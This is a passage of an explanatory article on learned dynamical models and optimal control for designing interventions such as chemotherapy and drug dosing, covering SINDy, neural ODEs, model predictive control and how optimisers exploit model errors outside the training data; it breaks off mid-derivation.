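# Designing interventions with learned dynamical models, and the risk of extrapolating beyond their training data

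## What is a learned dynamical model?

A learned dynamical model is a mathematical description of how a system changes over time, fitted to recorded measurements. The system may be a tumour under treatment, a patient's blood sugar, a brain, or the hot plasma in a fusion reactor. Researchers use such models to forecast and to design interventions. To design an intervention, a computer uses the model to search for the dose, current or other signal that should bring the system to a desired state. The measurements constrain the model only under the conditions they cover, but the search can select an intervention that takes the system outside those conditions, where the model's predictions may be wrong.

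### A tumour and a drug

*Linear and Non-Linear Optimal Control Methods to Determine the Best Chemotherapy Schedule* (Liliopoulos, Stavrakakis and Dimas, 2025) works out schedules for gemcitabine, a chemotherapy drug for pancreatic cancer, using data from mice with human pancreatic tumours. One of its two models describes the animal at any moment by five numbers: the mass of tumour cells still dividing, the mass of cells in each of three stages of dying, and the amount of drug in the body. These numbers are the state. The dose is the control input, or action, because the experimenter sets it. The desired outcome is for all five numbers to be zero.

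To optimise the schedule by computer, the designer expresses this goal as an objective function, here ½∫(xᵀQx + Ru²)dt, where x is the state, u the dose, and Q and R are weights. Larger tumours and larger doses both increase its value, and the best schedule is the one that minimises it. Biology does not determine the weights, and Liliopoulos and colleagues chose theirs by trial and error. Their equations also leave out toxicity, so the only protection against a toxic schedule is a limit of 200 mg per kilogram of body weight on each dose.

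The choice of input also matters. Many published optimisations treat the concentration of a drug in the body as the input, but *Optimal Control of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy in a Heart-Tumour Model* points out that a clinic cannot hold concentration to a chosen curve. The clinic sets the rate at which the drug goes in, so concentration belongs to the state. The outcome has to be chosen too. In *Adaptive and sequential cancer therapies emerge from treatment schedule optimization*, Kocher, Deasy and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm that can either minimise tumour burden or maximise the time before the cancer progresses, and a doctor could reasonably want either.

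### Two descriptions of one system

A dynamical model can answer the question "how fast is the state changing now?" or the question "where will the state be later?". The answer to "how fast" is the vector field, f, in the equation

dx/dt = f(x, u).

The function f takes the current state and input and returns the rate of change of every number in the state. The flow operator, or flow map, takes the starting state x(0), the inputs over an interval and the length of that interval, and returns the later state x(t). *Model reduction in time* (2026) explains how integration connects the two for a system without inputs. The later state is the starting state plus the integral of the velocity over the interval. With inputs, this becomes x(t) = x(0) + ∫f(x(s), u(s))ds, with s running from 0 to t.

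Drug clearance is a simple example. If the amount of drug in the body, q, obeys dq/dt = −kq + u, where u is the infusion rate and k is a constant, then the right-hand side is the vector field. (The drug equation in the mouse model has this form.) With no infusion, the flow operator maps q(0) to q(t) = q(0)e^(−kt). With k = 0.1 per hour and 100 mg in the body, the vector field gives a rate, −10 mg per hour, while the flow operator for ten hours gives an amount, 36.8 mg. Applying the ten-hour map twice gives 13.5 mg, the same as applying the twenty-hour map once. A steady infusion adds (u/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) to the solution, so 5 mg per hour would leave 68.4 mg after ten hours. Differentiating the flow operator at t = 0 gives back the vector field, so the two descriptions contain the same information about the system.

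The vector field and the flow map differ more when they have to be learned from data. Suppose a nurse takes two blood samples ten hours apart, which show 100 mg and then 36.8 mg. This pair is already an example of the ten-hour flow map. Learning the vector field requires a rate, and the obvious estimate from the same pair is −6.3 mg per hour, more than a third smaller in magnitude than the true initial rate. But the ten-hour map doesn't give a value for hour three.

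Of the two mouse models, the five-number model is a mechanistic vector field. Its equations come from pharmacology, and only its constants are estimated from the mouse data. The other is a linear flow map that predicts the next tumour weight from the three previous weights and the three previous doses. It needs that history because weight alone does not give the whole state, since two tumours of equal weight can hold very different numbers of dying cells. Churchill and Xiu (2023), in *Flow Map Learning for Unknown Dynamical Systems*, treat it as a general rule that when the data contain only some of the state variables, a model of those variables needs some of their past values.

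Liliopoulos and colleagues fitted both models to gemcitabine experiments from their own laboratories and optimised the dose on each. With the linear model, treatment started at 130 to 140 mg/kg and the tumour disappeared. With the five-number model, treatment started at the 200 mg/kg cap, and the tumour shrank but persisted at a small weight while the controller continued dosing. The recommended schedule therefore depended on the choice of model. It is not known which schedule is better, because both were tested only in simulation, though the team reported that animal tests were under way.

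### How researchers fit them

*Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Hess, Götz and Durstewitz, 2026) groups methods for learning dynamical models by whether they approximate the vector field or the flow operator.

The simplest way to learn a vector field is sparse regression, usually called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). *SINDy with Control* (Fasel, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) describes the method for systems with inputs. The user records the state and the input at many moments, estimates the rate of change at each, and writes down a library of candidate terms: a constant, x, u, x², xu and so on. A regression then selects the few terms whose weighted sum reproduces the rates, with a penalty on every term it keeps. For the drug above, a good fit would keep q with the coefficient −0.1 and u with the coefficient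 1, and drop everything else. The method needs little data because it assumes that the true equation has few terms and that the library contains them. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control* (2017) found that SINDy predicted and controlled better than neural networks when data were noisy and scarce. However, SINDy needs reasonably accurate rates of change, which are hard to get from clinical records. *A review of mechanistic learning in mathematical oncology* (Metzcar, Jutzeler and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as an obstacle in cancer research, where measurements are few and noisy.

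A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, represents f with a neural network instead of a library. Training does not require estimating rates. As *Learning Hidden Ecological and Epidemic Processes in a Reduced-Order Space* (2026) describes, a numerical solver integrates the network's vector field from the first measured state, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch between the resulting trajectory and the record. The method assumes little more than that some smooth f exists and that the state is complete, so it relies more on the data. *Adaptive tumor growth forecasting via neural & universal ODEs* (2025) fits a single curve, tumour volume, using a network with hidden layers of 128, 128, 64 and 64 units, or roughly 29,000 adjustable weights.

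For systems with random dynamics, a neural stochastic differential equation adds a second learned function that sets the size of the random perturbations. The model then predicts a distribution of possible futures instead of a single one, and training fits this distribution to the data. *Learning Stochastic Dynamical System via Flow Map Operator* (2023) applies the same idea to flow operators, training a map that takes the current state and outputs a random sample of the next state.

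Most models that learn a flow operator are neural networks that step forward in time. In the simplest version, which Churchill and Xiu describe, the network trains on pairs of consecutive states and learns to predict the second from the first. Applying it repeatedly gives a long forecast, but small errors can build up. Churchill and Xiu found that training on several steps at once remedied this; five to ten steps worked well, while one to three gave unreliable results. Recurrent networks also carry an internal state from step to step, which lets them compensate for unmeasured variables. The network of Hess and colleagues accepts external inputs, which could include a dose. To keep training stable on chaotic systems, they pull the internal state partway back towards the data at every step. These methods assume a fixed time step and records long enough to capture the system's slow behaviour.

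Operator learning learns the map from a starting state and an entire input signal to the resulting trajectory. *Data-Driven Learning of Unknown Nonlinear Differential Equations Using Functional Analysis* (2026) notes that such methods use input and state data over a bounded time interval. *RHYME-XT* (2026) applies operator learning to controlled systems, using a recurrent network that reads a sequence of inputs, each held constant for a fixed interval. It is unusually explicit in assuming that all inputs stay below a fixed bound and that the state remains inside a set that those inputs never drive it out of.

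Hybrid models keep the equations that scientists trust and use a network to learn the rest. For example, a model could use a hand-written equation for the clearance of gemcitabine and learn only how the drug kills cells. The known equations reduce the amount of data needed. In a comparison by Metzcar and colleagues, two or three scans can be enough to fit a mechanistic tumour model to one patient, whereas a deep network predicting response to radiotherapy needed data from hundreds of patients. But the learned term can be hard to interpret, because it may compensate, unnoticed, for a wrong constant or a missing variable and still improve the fit, as Rabiei, Rempala and colleagues (2026) warn in *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology*.

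### The training domain and four ways out of it

A model's training domain is the range of states, actions, system parameters and time spans that its data covered. Using the model outside that range is extrapolation. Rabiei and colleagues point out that, for any kind of learned dynamics, low error inside the training domain does not establish accuracy outside it.

The system may reach states that were never recorded. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a neuron that can rest or fire in a steady rhythm. Recordings of the resting cell may contain no information about the rhythm, so a model fitted to them can be very accurate near rest but wrong about the effect of a strong current.

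An intervention may involve an action that is absent from the training data, such as a larger dose. *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing* (Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on simulated patients, including an existing neural model developed by others. In one test, the training patients received 400 or 800 mg of a drug, and the models had to predict the effect of a 1,200 mg loading dose. The existing model's predictions of patients' total exposure to the drug had a median error of 91%, compared with 7.5% for a model in which every dose adds to the drug state in proportion to its size. The simulated patients followed that rule, so the test favoured the model that had it built in, but the gap shows how little the training data alone constrained predictions for the larger dose.

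An action can also be new to a model even when it lies within the range of the training data. In another simulation by Maurel and colleagues, of kidney transplant patients taking the drug tacrolimus, a neural model trained on single visits estimated exposure at the patient's current dose with a median error of 11.9%. For a different dose to the same patient, the error was 60.4%, and the predicted response to the change was about four times too weak. The model could fit every visit without learning what the dose does, because the blood samples from a visit already show how much drug is in the patient. Retraining on patients seen at two doses, with patient characteristics added, reduced the error for a different dose to 15.9%. The training data must therefore cover combinations of states and actions.

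The system itself may differ from the one the model was trained on, most often because it is another patient. The constants in the equations then change, such as the clearance rate k, and the vector field becomes f(x, u, p), where p stands for the parameters. A model fitted to people who clear a drug slowly may be wrong for someone who clears it fast. Researchers now train single models on whole families of systems, but according to *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026), earlier models of this kind usually needed further data once the parameters left the range seen in training.

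Finally, a model can leave its training data by predicting at times the data don't cover. The tumour-volume network described above was trained on a record from t = 22 to t = 32, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its equation takes time as an input, so beyond t = 32 it has to use time values that never occurred in training. Churchill and Xiu consider this hopeless for any method because extrapolation in time is so unstable. They leave time out of their models, which only map a state to the next state. A long forecast is then safe as long as the predicted states resemble those in the training data. Much of the problem of forecasting further ahead, though not all of it, becomes the problem of handling new states.

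### Forecasting, control and the shortage of experiments

A forecaster needs to predict what will happen if things go on as they did in the records, while a controller needs to predict what would happen under many possible actions, including some that nobody has taken. The tacrolimus model shows that a model can do the first well and the second poorly. A model that forecasts poorly can also be useful for control. Fasel and colleagues fitted a linear model to a simulated epidemic, and its forecasts diverged from the simulation after about 150 days. Yet when a controller used it to set restrictions, checking the state of the epidemic every week, infections stayed below the limit of 5% of the population. The weekly correction made up for much of the model's error, though the interventions cost more than those based on a SINDy model.

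Control also changes the data the model is applied to. A policy that works moves the system, perhaps into states with little training data. An optimiser can also end up choosing actions because the model is wrong about them, a problem called model exploitation.

In the epidemic example, Fasel and colleagues produced training data in ways that are impossible in a real epidemic. They switched the transmission rate up and down in a nearly random pattern for 100 simulated days, which is a very efficient way to learn the input's effect. They also took the rates of change directly from the simulator's equations rather than from measurements. An engineer can often vary a real machine's inputs in a similar way, within safe limits, but someone working offline has only a fixed set of past records and cannot run new experiments.

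Medical models mostly learn offline, from data that already exist. Doctors may not give a patient a random dose just to train a model, because it could cause harm. With tacrolimus, which protects a transplanted kidney, the margin between too little and too much is narrow. Cancer outcomes can take months or years to appear, and no patient can go back and have the other treatment. Trials add limited variety. Liliopoulos and colleagues describe how trials establish the highest dose that people tolerate and then test how well it works for the average patient, which leaves most possible schedules untried. Kocher and colleagues observe that most chemotherapy is given at that maximum, as often as possible. A hospital's records may therefore cover thousands of patients but only a handful of schedules.

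Within that handful, doctors also raise and lower doses in response to the patient. The simulated cancer data in *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time* (2026) imitate this by making each dose depend on the average tumour diameter over the previous 15 days. A model fitted to such records can confuse the effect of a dose with the reason for giving it. Tacrolimus data are better than most, because doctors measure the drug in the blood and adjust the dose. But they adjust it to reach a target exposure, so the data seldom include doses that nobody expected to reach that target.

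## How is an intervention computed from a learned model?

After a designer writes an objective function, a computer uses the learned model to predict the effects of possible actions and searches for those that minimise the objective. Its only information about the real system comes from the model and any measurements taken during the intervention. Methods differ in how much they use these measurements, which largely determines how much the model's errors affect the patient or machine.

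### The optimal control problem

Engin and Isler (2023), in *Neural Optimal Control using Learned System Dynamics*, set out the problem in its standard form. Find the input u(t), from time 0 to time T, that minimises

J = ∫L(x, u)dt + G(x(T)),

given the starting state x(0), the dynamics dx/dt = f(x, u) and limits on u. The running cost L accumulates throughout the treatment, while the final cost G depends only on where the system ends up. The mouse objective of Liliopoulos and colleagues was a running cost with no final cost, and their cap of 200 mg/kg was the limit on u. Designers can also add a penalty for leaving the training data. When nobody knows f, a learned approximation takes its place, and the solution is then the best input for the approximation, which may not be the best input for the system.

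A fuller example comes from cancer immunotherapy. Zhang, Ding and Zhu (2026), in *From forward-backward sweep to backpropagation for optimal control in tumor-immune dynamics*, use a published model with five state variables: cancer cells (C), a tumour antigen, an inflammatory signal, T cells that kill cancer cells (E) and T cells that don't. Two antibody drugs, anti-CTLA-4 and anti-PD-1, shift T cells towards the killing kind. The inputs v₁ and v₂ are the fractions of each drug's target receptors that it occupies, so both must lie between 0 and 1. Over 100 days the cost is

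J = ∫[0.001C + ½(v₁² + v₂²)]dt + 0.01C(T) − E(T).

The squared terms stand for toxicity, and the last term rewards a schedule that leaves killer T cells behind to fight any remaining disease.

### Direct shooting

The most straightforward method is direct shooting, which starts with a guessed plan, simulates it, calculates how small changes in the plan would affect the cost, and adjusts the plan to reduce it. For example, suppose a drug clears according to dq/dt = −0.1q + u, and a patient has 100 mg in the body. The doctor wants 80 mg at hour ten, so the final cost is (q(10) − 80)². A first guess of 5 mg per hour gives 68.4 mg. Each extra milligram per hour adds 6.32 mg to the final amount, so the derivative of the cost is 2 × (−11.6) × 6.32, or about −147. The negative sign means a faster infusion lowers the cost. Repeated adjustments settle at 6.84 mg per hour.

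A realistic plan has hundreds of values, one for each dose or time step, and testing them one at a time would be slow. A second, backward calculation gives all the derivatives at once. It computes the adjoint p(t), which is the change in the remaining cost per unit of extra state at time t. The adjoint starts from the derivative of the final cost at time T and runs backwards through

dp/dt = −∂L/∂x − (∂f/∂x)ᵀp.

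In the example, p is −23.2 at hour ten and −8.5 at hour zero, because only 37% of a milligram given at hour zero remains at hour ten. The derivative of the cost with respect to the input at time t is ∂L/∂u + (∂f/∂u)ᵀp.

In the classical theory, Pontryagin's maximum principle combines the running cost and the dynamics in one function, the Hamiltonian H = L + pᵀf. Along an optimal plan, the state follows the model forwards in time, the adjoint follows its equation backwards, and the input minimises H at every moment. Direct shooting adjusts the input using the derivative ∂H/∂u, so once this derivative is zero throughout the plan, and if no dose limit applies, the plan meets Pontryagin's first-order conditions. Adding a running cost of ½Ru² to the drug example would make the condition Ru + p = 0. The best infusion rate would then rise steadily to 2.7 times its starting value, because the body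 clears less of a late dose before the deadline.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and they are difficult to solve directly. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) attributes this difficulty to boundary conditions at both ends of the time interval. A common remedy, multiple shooting, divides the interval into segments, simulates each separately and requires each segment to end where the next begins.

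A neural network can also represent the plan. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a network that takes the time as input and outputs the dose, with its weights trained to lower J. The differential equation may be entirely hand-written, so using a network for the plan does not mean the dynamics were learned.

Böttcher (2025), in *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks*, used a neural network to control a model of eleven groups of gut microbes, whose growth and interaction rates earlier researchers had estimated from mouse data. The network produced a ten-day antibiotic course that suppressed a simulated infection with *Clostridioides difficile*. A constant daily dose over the same ten days failed to clear the infection and had a loss more than ten times higher. However, Böttcher used a hypothetical antibiotic, setting its effect to −1 on *C. difficile* and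 to zero on everything else, so the part of the model that mattered most for the plan was assumed rather than estimated from the mouse data.

Direct shooting relies on the model over the whole horizon. It needs accurate derivatives as well as accurate predictions, because the derivatives determine the direction in which it adjusts the plan. A network can fit the rates of change well and still have inaccurate derivatives. Engin and Isler tried training networks on the true derivatives too. With their best-performing type of network, this reduced the mean prediction error on three simulated systems but raised it from 1.3 to 15.6 on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They could get the true derivatives from the simulators' equations, but hospital records don't contain them.

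### A test where the equations are known

Zhang and colleagues used direct shooting with a neural network as the plan. The network has 338 weights and takes only time as input, and its last layer keeps both drug levels between 0 and 1. They took the immunotherapy equations as given, so their study tests the optimiser but not the effect of model error.

They compared it with the forward-backward sweep, the usual method in mathematical biology. The sweep starts from a guessed schedule, runs the state forwards and the adjoint backwards, and computes the doses that minimise H. It then clips those doses to the allowed range, averages them with the previous schedule and repeats. The team ran both methods on 16 scenarios, combining four starting conditions with four values of the rate at which killer T cells are switched off. With standard settings, the sweep failed on 14. The unclipped dose was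 often 10 to 1,000 times the permitted maximum, so clipping pushed it to 0 or 1 at almost every moment. A small change in one round then flipped the doses in the next, and the sweep alternated between two schedules indefinitely.

Much smaller steps allowed the sweep to converge on 15 of the 16 scenarios, in up to 87 minutes each. The network converged on all 16 in 4 to 32 minutes, typically taking a half to a fifth of the sweep's time. This difference should be treated with some caution because the sweep could stop while still far from a solution. It stopped when successive schedules differed by less than 0.1%, but its steps could shrink to 0.1% of the distance to the new target, so small steps alone could satisfy the rule.

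The paper also gives a theorem that when the gradient of the training loss is zero, the schedule satisfies Pontryagin's first-order conditions, up to an error that depends on the solver's tolerances and the square of the time step. The proof does not fully justify this, because a zero gradient for 338 weights means only that 338 weighted averages of ∂H/∂u over time are zero, and ∂H/∂u could still be nonzero at some moments. For a flexible network the two conditions should be close, but the result is better treated as an approximation.

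In the scenario closest to the published parameters, the trained schedule was a burst of both drugs for about ten days, which brought the cancer close to zero, followed by no treatment. The schedule kept this shape when Zhang and colleagues varied each cost weight by up to 50% in either direction, but not when they changed the form of the cost. When the cost penalised any tumour cells after day 30, the schedule held anti-PD-1 at its maximum for about 45 days. They chose the weights to put the terms on a similar scale and did not calibrate them to clinical outcomes. They also acknowledge that training finds a local optimum, which may not be the global one. So even with perfect equations, the recommended treatment depends heavily on how the objective is written.

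### Model predictive control

The methods so far produce a fixed plan, which Böttcher calls open-loop control because the input depends on time but not on the state. Any error in the model affects the result uncorrected, since the doses don't respond to what happens during treatment. Model predictive control (MPC) repeats the same kind of optimisation as treatment proceeds. At each step, the controller measures the state, plans over a limited horizon and applies only the first action of the plan.

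The drug example shows how replanning reduces the effect of model error. Suppose the patient really clears the drug at 0.12 per hour, while the model has 0.1. The fixed plan of 6.84 mg per hour then ends at 69.9 mg, about 10 mg short of the target. Suppose instead that the doctor measures the drug every hour and uses the same wrong model to recompute the infusion needed to reach 80 mg at hour ten. The first infusion rate is the same. After an hour the patient has 95.1 mg, less than the model predicted, so the doctor raises the rate slightly. The rate keeps rising, to 10.5 mg per hour in the last hour, and the patient ends at 78.5 mg. The model is still wrong, but each new plan starts from the measured amount, so the error has only one hour to grow before the next measurement corrects it. The weekly correction in the epidemic simulation of Fasel and colleagues worked the same way.

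Feedback of this kind corrects errors about the state of the system, but it helps much less with errors about the effect of an action and can make them worse. In the tacrolimus simulation of Maurel and colleagues, one model predicted a response to a dose change that was about four times too weak. If exposure is proportional to dose, a controller using this model to correct a shortfall would make a dose change four times too large. The patient would end up with an excess three times the size of the original shortfall, and the next correction would triple the error again. Partial corrections would reduce the danger. Feedback also needs timely measurements, which a controller for cancer treatment may not get.

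When the model is exact, replanning gives no advantage. Böttcher compared a neural plan with model predictive control (MPC), which replans at each step, on a small nonlinear problem with known equations, where the best possible cost is 1.55. The neural plan cost 1.56 and ended almost exactly on target. MPC cost 1.73 and ended with one of the two state variables at 0.29 instead of 0.25. Part of the gap arises because MPC minimised a different objective at each step, a mixture of target error, input changes and effort.

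MPC relies on the model for a shorter time than a fixed plan does, usually only as far as its planning horizon. The choice of horizon is a compromise. In one of the immunotherapy scenarios, the cancer can lie dormant for roughly 100 days and then return quickly. Over a 20-day horizon, continued treatment during the dormant period would have no predicted benefit unless the controller's final cost accounted for the relapse. A horizon long enough to include the relapse would depend on predictions 100 days ahead.

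MPC also has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which takes time. The delay hardly matters for a weekly dose, but it does for machines that need fast responses. Wolf, Botteghi and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Efficient Data-Driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems*, give it as a reason to train a policy in advance when controlling fluid flows.

### Training a policy in simulation

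A policy takes the current state and returns an action. It is computed beforehand, so it can respond to measurements without a new optimisation. Engin and Isler first fitted a network to the dynamics, using states and actions sampled uniformly from the whole allowed range. They then drew many starting states, simulated the trajectories that an initially untrained policy produced in the learned model, and adjusted the policy to lower the average cost. Another network learned the value function, which gives the lowest cost still to come from any state, and the value function's equations helped to guide the policy. They did not use the true equations again until they tested the policy.

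For the quadrotor, whose state has twelve variables, each policy was tested from 1,000 starting states. The average final error was 0.07 for a policy trained on the true equations and 0.57, about eight times as much, for the policy trained on the learned model. The second policy received the true state throughout the flight, but it had learned how to react to that state from the model, so feedback could not remove the model's errors about the effect of the motors. The training data were also close to ideal, since uniform sampling covers every region of states and actions, including ones that would be unsafe for a real drone or patient.

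Policy training requires a model to be adequate over the widest range of conditions, including the full length of the simulated trajectories, every starting state, and all the actions that the policy tries while it is still bad. The model does not always have to supply derivatives. Wolf and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error from the scores of its actions and needs only simulated outcomes. Their method switches between the learned model and the full system, a detailed fluid simulation, to collect new data from the states the policy visits. They point out that with many state variables and actions it is hard to collect enough data to cover the possibilities. Someone working offline cannot switch to the full system, so mistakes that the policy makes in the model go uncorrected until a patient receives the treatment.

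### From a simple model to a detailed one

*Optimization and Control of Agent-Based Models in Biology* proposes solving the control problem on a simple model, testing the solution in a detailed simulation, and only then applying it to the actual system. The detailed simulation is an agent-based model, which follows individual cells or molecules as they move and interact by random rules. Such models are hard to optimise directly because they have no equations to differentiate.

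Böttcher, Fonseca and Laubenbacher (2025) carried out the first two stages in *Control of medical digital twins with artificial neural networks*. A medical digital twin is a computational model of a patient that doctors update with the patient's data, though the models they used represented no actual patient. One model simulated a metabolic pathway with four reactions, in which enzymes turn a substrate into two end products. The controller set the inflow of substrate over 50,000 time steps. The loss was the total amount of substrate divided by the total amount of end products, so a low value meant little waste.

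The team's simple model, or surrogate, was a few differential equations with constants fitted to runs of the full simulation. They trained a neural network on the surrogate to choose an inflow that varied over time, then applied that inflow to the full model. The network supplied almost no substrate for the first few thousand steps, when the pathway still had plenty, and increased the supply as the stock ran down. Its loss was 3.61 in the surrogate and 3.60 (±0.03) over 100 runs of the full model. The best constant inflow had a loss of 3.73 in the surrogate and 3.71 (±0.04) in the full model, so the improvement was 0.12 in the surrogate and 0.11 in the full model. This is only about 3%, but it was achieved without any feedback that could have masked errors in the surrogate.

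The earlier study behind the method helps explain this success. In *Optimal control of agent-based models via surrogate modeling*, Fonseca, Böttcher and colleagues (2025) designed the pathway so that its average behaviour follows Michaelis–Menten kinetics, the standard law for enzymes, in which the reaction rate levels off when substrate is abundant. The surrogate used equations of the same form. The training runs included constant inflows of 0.2 and 1 molecule per time step, on either side of the best constant value, 0.7. The surrogate had not been trained on inflows that varied over time, but its equations still applied because the reaction rates depend only on the amounts present at each moment. Averaging over many molecules kept random variation small.

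Surrogates with the wrong form did badly on the same pathway. Fonseca and colleagues tried linear and quadratic equations and a generic power-law model called an S-system, and none of them had a best inflow within the range tested. Matching the loss closely did not guarantee the right action either. The Michaelis–Menten surrogate matched the full model's losses well but gave a best constant inflow of about 0.9. Another power-law model, which included the pathway's reaction structure, predicted the losses much less accurately but gave a better estimate, about 0.6. Böttcher and colleagues caution that neural surrogates may fail when the parameters of the digital twin change, and may overfit more easily than mechanistic ones.

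Both teams also studied a simulated population of wolves, sheep and grass, aiming to halve the number of wolves and increase the number of sheep by 10%. An exhaustive search on the full model found that this required removing 0.83% of the sheep and 0.45% of the wolves at each time step. Böttcher and colleagues also trained a controller directly on the full model, without a surrogate, and obtained removal rates of 0.83% for sheep and 0.47% for wolves. This approach requires running the full model many times.

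Fonseca and colleagues fitted their surrogates to this population twice, once to runs without any removals and once to a set that also included runs with heavy removals, 2% of the sheep or 1.5% of the wolves. They set these removals above the level they expected to need, so that the search for the best rate would be interpolation. All four surrogates fitted both ways gave clearly better answers with the second set, and the data mattered more than the choice of equations. A fifth, linear surrogate could fit only one run without removals. The best rate computed from it was to remove 8.84% of the sheep at each step, more than ten times the right amount.

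## Why does optimisation drive a learned model outside its training data?

The linear model that recommended removing ten times too many sheep might still have forecast an undisturbed population well enough. It failed when a search used it to compare removal rates not in its data.

An optimiser compares the model's predictions for many possible actions and returns the action with the best prediction. An action can have the best prediction because it is good or because the model is wrong about it in a favourable direction, and comparing predictions does not distinguish the two cases.

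### One dose, worked through

Suppose the true benefit of a dose u is 2u − u². It rises to 1 at a dose of 1, then falls to 0 at a dose of 2, where side effects cancel the gain. Every patient in the records received a dose between 0 and 0.5. The curve is almost straight over that range, so an analyst fits the line 1.5u.

| Dose | Predicted benefit | True benefit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.4375 | −0.0625 |
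| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

For doses between 0 and 0.5, the line is never wrong by more than 0.0625, and a test on further patients from the same hospital would confirm this. An optimiser that may choose any dose from 0 to 2 picks 2, because the line is highest there. The line predicts a benefit of 3 at that dose, but the actual benefit is 0, and the best dose would have been 1.

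The line overestimates the benefit of a dose picked at random between 0 and 2 by 0.83 on average. It overestimates the benefit of the optimiser's dose by 3, the largest error in the range. The optimiser also picks the highest dose it is allowed, so the limit on the dose determines the recommendation and the data hardly matter. With a limit of 0.5, it would have picked 0.5, and the patient's benefit would have been 0.75, less than the best possible but much better than nothing.

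A better model would avoid the problem, but the data may not show which model is better. If the measurements are few and their noise is much larger than 0.06, they can't distinguish the line from the true curve, although the best dose is 2 under one and 1 under the other.

This is called model exploitation, although the optimiser has no information about where the model is wrong. It searches for high predictions, and the model's overestimates produce them. *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* (Schneider, Manten and Kilbertus, 2026) describes the same danger for whole treatment plans. A new plan may take patients into conditions with few past records, where the search finds plans that look good only in the model's predictions.

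### Selection alone produces optimism

Part of the problem would remain even if the model never left its training data. Suppose ten doses all have a true benefit of 1, and a study estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation is about 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.15 on average. With a thousand doses, it will be about 1.32. The true benefit of the chosen dose is still 1, so the average overestimate grows with the number of options.

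This is the optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) attributes it to Smith and Winkler, who showed in 2006 that estimates for selected options are too high on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) similarly argues that when a decision is chosen to minimise the average cost in a dataset, that average tends to be lower than the decision's cost on new cases.

In the example with ten equal doses, the only harm from selection is that the chosen dose does worse than predicted. When the options differ, the search can also choose an overestimated option over a better one. The data limit the size of overestimates inside the training domain but not outside it, so when a search covers both regions, the largest overestimates are likely to lie outside. Optimisation therefore tends to move away from the data even though the objective does not reward doing so.

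*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real system. The fitted line is exploitable because it wrongly ranks a dose of 2 above a dose of 1. The paper proves that, for systems with finitely many states and actions, every imperfect model is exploitable if the set of policies includes all small variations of some policy. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies in the same order as the real system, and cases in which all policies score the same. Restricting the search to policies that are close to optimal doesn't remove the problem.

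The theorem is weaker than it may sound. Any model whose ranking differs from the true one must disagree with it about some pair of policies. The theorem adds only that the model must rank at least one pair in the opposite order, so the disagreements cannot all be ties. This reversal may be tiny, and an optimiser may never come across it. Whether exploitation does harm in practice is an empirical question.

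### Longer searches and worse plans

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect by running a plan in the simulator after every round of a search. It used published models that predict how a camera's view changes in response to actions. In one task, Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws the next 300 near those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Each round optimises more thoroughly against the same model.

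The predicted cost kept falling, but the share of the 148 problems that the plan actually solved rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when the search ran for 60. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that at least one earlier plan had solved.

To find out why, Tian and colleagues took 50 candidate plans from a single round and ran them all in the simulator. At round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did. Early rounds discard plans that are bad both in the model and in reality. Later, the remaining candidates all look about equally good, and most of the difference in their predicted costs is model error.

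On Wall, the error came from a fault in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the camera images, but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both and so underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, although its error on test data was normal. The failing plans contained actions that were too large. When the team corrected the recorded positions and trained the model further, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%.

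Forbidding actions larger than those in the training data does not reliably prevent these failures. On Wall, it raised success only to 52%. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, it did not change the failure rate, because only 3% of the planned actions were out of range. The plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, much as the tacrolimus model mispredicted a change between two ordinary doses.

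Six of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested were largely unaffected, and in these the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems solved earlier. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans by following the gradients of a learned model, also found little exploitation on a task of swinging up a two-link arm, where predicted and actual returns differed only slightly. The paper suggests this was because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

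*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that, in simulated robot navigation, a planner that combined gradients with random sampling was no more optimistic than sampling alone, even though a gradient points directly towards higher predictions. All its planners overestimated their returns, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. The method estimates long-term returns optimistically by design, which explains much of this. The kind of search may therefore matter less than how long it runs and whether the model has a large error within its reach.

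### How errors grow over a long simulation

The dose example involved a single decision. A plan for a dynamical system relies on a simulation, so errors that build up over time matter too.

A standard result bounds the gap E between the real system and the model when both start from the same state and receive the same inputs. The bound depends on e, the largest error in the learned vector field, meaning the largest difference between the true and predicted rates of change. It also depends on the model's Lipschitz constant L. If two states differ by some amount, their predicted rates of change differ by at most L times that amount.

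The gap grows for two reasons. Even at the correct state the model's rate is wrong, by at most e. The simulation is also no longer at the correct state, which changes the rate by at most a further L × E. Together,

dE/dt ≤ e + LE.

Since the gap starts at zero, it can never exceed the solution of the equation dE/dt = e + LE. After a time T that solution is

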